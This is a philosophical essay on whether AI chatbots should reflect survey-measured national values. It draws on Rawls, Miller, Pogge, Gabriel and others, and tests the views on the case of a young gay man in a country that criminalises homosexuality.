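"France values secularism" can mean at least three things. It can mean that most French people want to keep religion out of public life, or that French institutions are committed to doing so under a constitution that calls the republic secular. It can also mean that France is itself an agent, as a company or a court might be, with secularism as one of its goals.

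A survey average supports only a claim about what most people in a group value. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List calls such a summary of members' views an aggregate attitude. An aggregate attitude need not play any part in the group's life, and it is mainly useful to whoever calculates it. A French woman can live her whole life without learning the average French view of divorce, and nobody will reproach her for departing from it.

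As with "German values", it is often unclear whose views a statement about a nation summarises. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two statements about Russia. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally read as being about most Russians. A statement that Russia expected milder German peace terms in 1917 is about the diplomats at the negotiations. Speakers also rarely say how many members must agree before the group counts as believing something.

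Majority opinion may not even be consistent. List gives a standard example from voting theory, which a hypothetical country made up of three equal-sized groups can illustrate.

| | The state should stay out of private life | Same-sex relationships are a private matter | The state should stay out of same-sex relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
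| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every group's answers are consistent, but different majorities accept each premise and reject the conclusion. A survey about general principles would make the country look tolerant, while one about the specific policy would make it look intolerant. This does not surprise List, because a poll sample is not a single agent that has to keep its beliefs consistent. A developer who matched all three majority answers would build a model that contradicts itself.

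A group can also be committed to something that many of its members privately dislike. If the members of a choir agree to rehearse every Monday, and one singer stays at home because she would rather not go, the others can fairly object. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 160* explains, a private preference does not cancel a shared commitment, which normally lasts until the members end it together or someone withdraws in a recognised way. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in *Joint Commitment*, argues that such commitments are central to everyday ideas of collective belief and valuing. On her account, the French could still collectively value secularism after most of them had privately tired of it.

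Surveys are poor evidence of joint commitments because interviewers ask each person what she thinks, not what she and her fellow citizens have jointly committed to uphold. Constitutions and long-standing laws are better evidence, if citizens had some part in accepting them. Whether millions of strangers can make a joint commitment is debatable, although Gilbert has argued elsewhere that large political societies can.

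A nation must be more organised to count as an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals, acts on them and has some procedure for keeping them reasonably consistent. A parliament faced with the three groups in the table would have to resolve the contradiction, since it must either permit same-sex relationships or forbid them. Most states meet these conditions fairly well. But the agent is then the state, and its goals are the ones its institutions adopt, even if they differ from the survey average. The socialist values that China requires of AI are an official position of this kind.

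A civilization meets only the weakest of these standards. Researchers can calculate an average for the Confucian zone, but its people have never jointly committed to anything, and they have no common legislature or court to decide what they value. Someone who announces what Confucian civilization demands of AI therefore has no mandate from the people who supposedly belong to it. Some organisations come closer. The Catholic Church has a procedure for settling doctrine, but it speaks for Catholics everywhere rather than for the Latin American zone. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation represents governments, so any doubts about whether those governments speak for their people apply to it too.

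### Why peoples might deserve respect

A group can be an agent without its values deserving deference. An oil company is an agent, but few people think a chatbot should adopt its goals out of respect. List and Pettit, who argue that groups can be agents, hold that groups should have only the rights that benefit individuals.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave peoples a larger role in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book about how a liberal democracy should treat other societies. Rawls was known for a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. He imagined representatives of whole peoples choosing the rules for relations between societies. He thought they would want independence and equality for their peoples, and would not accept losses to their own people for the sake of greater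 gains elsewhere.

Rawls thought that some non-liberal peoples, which he called "decent", deserved equal standing with liberal ones. A decent society is peaceful, protects basic human rights and has a legal system whose officials sincerely believe that it serves the common good. It need not hold elections in which every citizen has one vote, but it must consult all the groups its members belong to. Those groups can dissent, and officials must give them a reasoned reply.

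Rawls imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other religions worship freely and can command troops. Dissent there has led to important reforms in women's rights. Rawls did not consider Kazanistan fully just, but he argued that liberal societies should accept it as an equal, because contempt from outside would breed resentment and because a decent society is more likely to reform itself if others respect it. He also thought it good for people to belong to a particular culture and take part in its public life.

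In *On Nationality* (1995), the British philosopher David Miller argues that a nation exists partly because its members believe that they belong together and recognise special obligations to one another. They also share a public culture, a set of understandings about how they should live together, which they revise through political debate. Miller concludes that nations have a good claim to govern themselves. His account supports the demand that a self-governing people have a say in the values of AI models built abroad.

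Both accounts give a developer a reason to respect a nation's decisions, but neither supports matching an AI's values to those of the nation's average citizen. For Rawls, respect depends on how a nation's institutions treat and consult people, which a survey of opinions about divorce does not measure. For Miller, a public culture comes out of debate, which averaging survey answers does not involve.

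### Why persons might come first

Cosmopolitans hold that people matter equally wherever they live. *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, by the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1992), identified three elements that all cosmopolitan views share. The ultimate units of moral concern are persons rather than families, religions or nations (individualism), every person has this status equally (universality), and everyone, not only a person's compatriots, must recognise that status (generality). Pogge's later *Cosmopolitanism* called the first element normative individualism.

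According to normative individualism, nations matter because of what they do for their members and for everyone else. The political theorist Alex Sager, who called methodological nationalism a cognitive bias in his article for LSE, points out that people usually think of development as something that happens to countries. When skilled workers leave a poor country for much higher wages, commentators call it a brain drain, even if more people end up better off. An individualist would also count what Ana, the Filipino nurse, gained by moving to Milan, together with any harm to the patients she left behind.

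The American political theorist Charles Beitz applied the same idea to wealth. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argued that trade had joined countries into one system of cooperation, so principles of justice should apply across borders. Rawls replied with an example in which two countries start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely rural life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, since each had freely chosen its path.

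A cosmopolitan can answer that a country's choice is not the choice of everyone in it. Some people in the rural country voted for industry, and others were born after the decision. The same answer applies when a nation decides which values its chatbots should have. The decision may bind citizens who opposed it, as laws do, but it does not make them share the majority's values.

Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, disputes the idea that societies have moral interests of their own. He still considers Rawls's theory a powerful challenge to cosmopolitanism, because it might justify many of the same policies from more modest premises. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, argues that Rawls makes allowances for non-liberal societies abroad that he would not make for citizens at home who reject liberalism. Pogge also asks why a decent society should have to reject normative individualism.

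Rawls partly answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that groups can deal with one another as equals even if their members are not equals within them. A government might consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. The reply is fair, but it concerns how organisations should treat each other. A chatbot talks to an individual churchgoer, and the churches' equality doesn't determine whether it should hold her to her bishop's views.

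Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of largely separate states. He says Rawls overlooked that global institutions influence how people live everywhere, and that a state's population is usually not a "people" in Rawls's sense. He thinks these oversights explain why Rawls proposed no principles for sharing wealth between countries or for conflicts between groups within a country.

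Rawls foresaw part of this objection. He accepted that conquest and immigration had mixed people of different cultures and memories in most democracies. He started from a simplified case in which citizens are united by "common sympathies", and hoped that the resulting principles would help with harder cases. A philosopher may reasonably simplify in this way, but a developer who has to choose one set of values for everybody in Nigeria or Belgium cannot, because its users will bring up the conflicts that Rawls set aside. AI companies are also a good example of Buchanan's first point, since a single model can influence homework and medical advice in a hundred countries.

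One reply in defense of nations comes from the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who in *Cosmopolitan Liberalism and its Limits* recalls his earlier phrase for the cosmopolitan outlook, the "class consciousness of frequent travelers". People with money and a strong passport can easily regard nations as optional, but a poor worker may depend on national institutions for her pension and her vote. This is a good reason to protect those institutions, and it is compatible with normative individualism because it appeals to what they do for the worker.

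Another objection is that nobody can care equally about eight billion people. Pogge agrees that requiring this of each person is unworkable, and applies his principle to institutions instead. Steinhoff, in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, thinks this version fails for much the same reasons. Either way, a chatbot resembles an institution more than a parent, who may favour their own child. A service with hundreds of millions of users has no obvious reason to favour some of them because of their citizenship.

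Some positions fall between the two camps. Ypi (2008) defends a "statist cosmopolitanism", in which states have moral standing of their own and are necessary for achieving equality between people everywhere. Pogge's 1992 article proposed dividing authority among nested levels of territory, with no level sovereign over everything. A developer could borrow that idea by following a city's rules on one matter, a country's on another and an international standard on a third.

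Pogge also denies that cosmopolitanism would make every society liberal. His minimum standard is that everyone should have secure access to what human rights protect, such as food and physical safety. Liberal societies might achieve this through the courts, and others through institutions that suit their own cultures. Pogge and Rawls therefore disagree less than their starting points suggest. Both accept non-liberal societies that protect basic rights, and both limit what a majority or a government may do to an individual.

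### Fair principles and human aspirations

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, brought this debate to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that researchers needed to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than discover which moral theory is true. Such principles would keep anyone from imposing their own values on everyone else.

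Gabriel discussed three ways to find such principles. Researchers could look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons, and he thought human rights were a promising candidate. They could ask what principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or discussion, as later experiments with members of the public did. Population matching most resembles the third approach, but it skips the step where people accept the procedure. For example, someone who answered a survey about divorce in 2018 did not agree to let her answer help determine how a chatbot treats her neighbours.

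Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that AI should reflect what people aspire to rather than their current attitudes. They also argue that every model should meet a fixed minimum standard, which they call a floor. The floor's objective is competence, meaning that the model solves the user's problem, and the model must pursue this objective while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. A model may refuse a request if it cannot meet all these conditions at once.

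Above the floor, they want models to adapt. A model should know local dietary customs, assume the right country's contract law, and present the range of reasonable views where people legitimately disagree, for example about economic growth and conservation. They object to models reproducing a population's values that breach the floor, such as the view that bribery is fine in a certain place.

Kazeev and Phan base their case partly on surveys. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. In the European Union, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. They present these figures as majority values that fail the floor, but the questions are about what happens rather than what is right. An Egyptian who says that connections decide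 who gets hired may be complaining. Their better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

An obvious objection is that the floor is itself a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be tested against something other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against results, and honesty against the model's own internal estimates, while lawfulness depends on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They add that people need all four to achieve almost any goal. This is a strong argument for accuracy, since a farmer in any culture wants a correct weather forecast. It is weaker support for the claim that the floor expresses everyone's aspirations, because Kazeev and Phan do not ask people in different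 countries what they aspire to.

### A hostile majority in a state without free elections

Suppose a country holds no free elections and punishes same-sex relations with prison. In a survey, 85% of its people say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A 19-year-old man there tells a chatbot that he is attracted to men and asks whether something is wrong with him and whether he should tell his parents.

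A model that matched the national distribution would condemn homosexuality in about 85% of such conversations. That figure is somewhat suspect, because people may hide tolerant opinions from an interviewer when the law is so harsh, and they may never have heard anyone defend same-sex relationships in public. But a free press and fair elections might not reverse the result. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys that find majorities against homosexuality in much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia, and some of those countries hold competitive elections. The harder question is what a developer should do if the 85% is sincere.

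Rawls's theory does not rule the country out merely because it lacks elections. If it consults every group and protects human rights, it could count as decent. If it protects those rights but gives its people no real say, Rawls would call it a "benevolent absolutism", which he did not count as well-ordered. His short list of human rights includes life, personal property and some liberty of conscience, but does not mention sexuality. His answer would be much clearer if the minority were religious, because a decent society may not persecute any religion. According to the philosopher Catherine Audard, some critics consider the conditions in *The Law of Peoples* for tolerating non-liberal societies too relaxed, while relativists such as John Gray criticize it as liberalism for the whole world.

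Even if the country is decent, Rawls's toleration would not require the chatbot to condemn the young man. It requires other societies to impose no sanctions on the country and to treat it as an equal. Rawls expected people in liberal societies to keep criticising it. A foreign company that declines to repeat the majority's judgement has not imposed a sanction.

On Miller's view, the majority's attitude would have more authority if it had resulted from a debate that gay citizens could join, which they can hardly do if speaking openly might send them to prison. A defender of nationality could still worry that a foreign chatbot with millions of users would change the country's public culture without its consent. That is a reason for the model not to campaign, but it can still answer the young man's questions honestly.

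For Pogge and Beitz, the young man matters as much as anyone in the majority. A survey average counts everyone's opinion equally, which may look individualist, but it doesn't give equal weight to what happens to each person. The young man could lose his home or his freedom if he gets a bad answer, whereas the people who disapprove of him lose almost nothing if he gets a kind one. Buchanan's objection also applies, since the country contains a conflict between groups that no single set of "national values" can settle.

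Gabriel's three methods give different results here. People behind a veil of ignorance would not know whether they were gay, so they would have a strong reason to protect the young man. A vote could go against him unless its rules protected minorities. An overlapping consensus on human rights would protect his life and safety, but governments disagree about whether those rights cover same-sex relationships. A developer who adopts Gabriel's general aim still has to choose a method, and that choice determines how far the young man is protected.

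Kazeev and Phan use the same kind of example to argue against pluralism about values. They report that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex relations, and estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries with hostile majorities. Their floor would stop a chatbot from telling the young man that he is ill, since the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. But it may not stop the chatbot from calling him sinful, because that is a moral judgement and need not contain any factual error or dishonesty.

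By Kazeev and Phan's own test, people may legitimately disagree about a value if no outside benchmark shows that one side is right and both sides meet a floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Hostility to gay people could pass that test. Kazeev and Phan plainly want to exclude it, but they would need a principle of equal treatment or human rights to do so, and the floor does not supply one. Lawfulness could even count against the young man, because they define the rule of law as the predictable and uniform application of rules, and a government can apply a cruel law uniformly.

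The young man also needs to know what the majority thinks, whichever theory the developer accepts. A useful answer would tell him that he is not ill, that most people around him disapprove, and that his parents may well disapprove too. It could then help him judge whether it is safe to tell them.

### Obeying a law and adopting an opinion

The chatbot should also tell him that same-sex relations are a crime in his country and what the penalty is. It can do this without suggesting that he deserves to be punished. Unlike a survey average, a law has a known author and a published text that courts can interpret, and it binds everyone in the territory whether they agree with it or not.

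Law and opinion also often diverge. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, yet parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 countries and territories. Bribery is illegal throughout the European Union, but many of its citizens see bribes or connections as the easiest way to get certain services. A developer who copied people's habits in Europe might therefore allow things it would have to forbid to comply with the law.

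Rawls argued that the law in a decent society creates real moral duties because it protects everyone's human rights and officials are willing to defend it in public. He thought that laws resting on force alone gave people grounds for resistance. A company may have to obey both kinds of law to stay in business, but only the first kind gives it a moral reason to do so.

Kazeev and Phan draw a more practical distinction between laws that require silence and laws that require falsehood. The European Union's "right to be forgotten," which lets people have certain information about themselves removed from search results, requires silence. A model can comply with such a law by reading it as narrowly as the law allows and telling the user that a legal restriction affected the answer. If the law forbids telling the user, the developer can publish a general description of the restrictions it applies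 in each country. A model can also refuse to discuss a subject rather than repeat an official falsehood about it. If a government insists that the model state the falsehood, no answer meets the minimum standard, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

If the young man's government ordered the chatbot not to discuss homosexuality, the model could tell him that a legal restriction prevents it from answering, provided the law lets it say so. If the government ordered it to call him diseased, Kazeev and Phan's floor would rule out compliance. But their distinction between silence and false statements would not cover an order for the company to report users like him to the police. The strongest reason to refuse that order is that the company would be helping to imprison him, and that reason depends on his rights as a person, regardless of his nation's average opinion.
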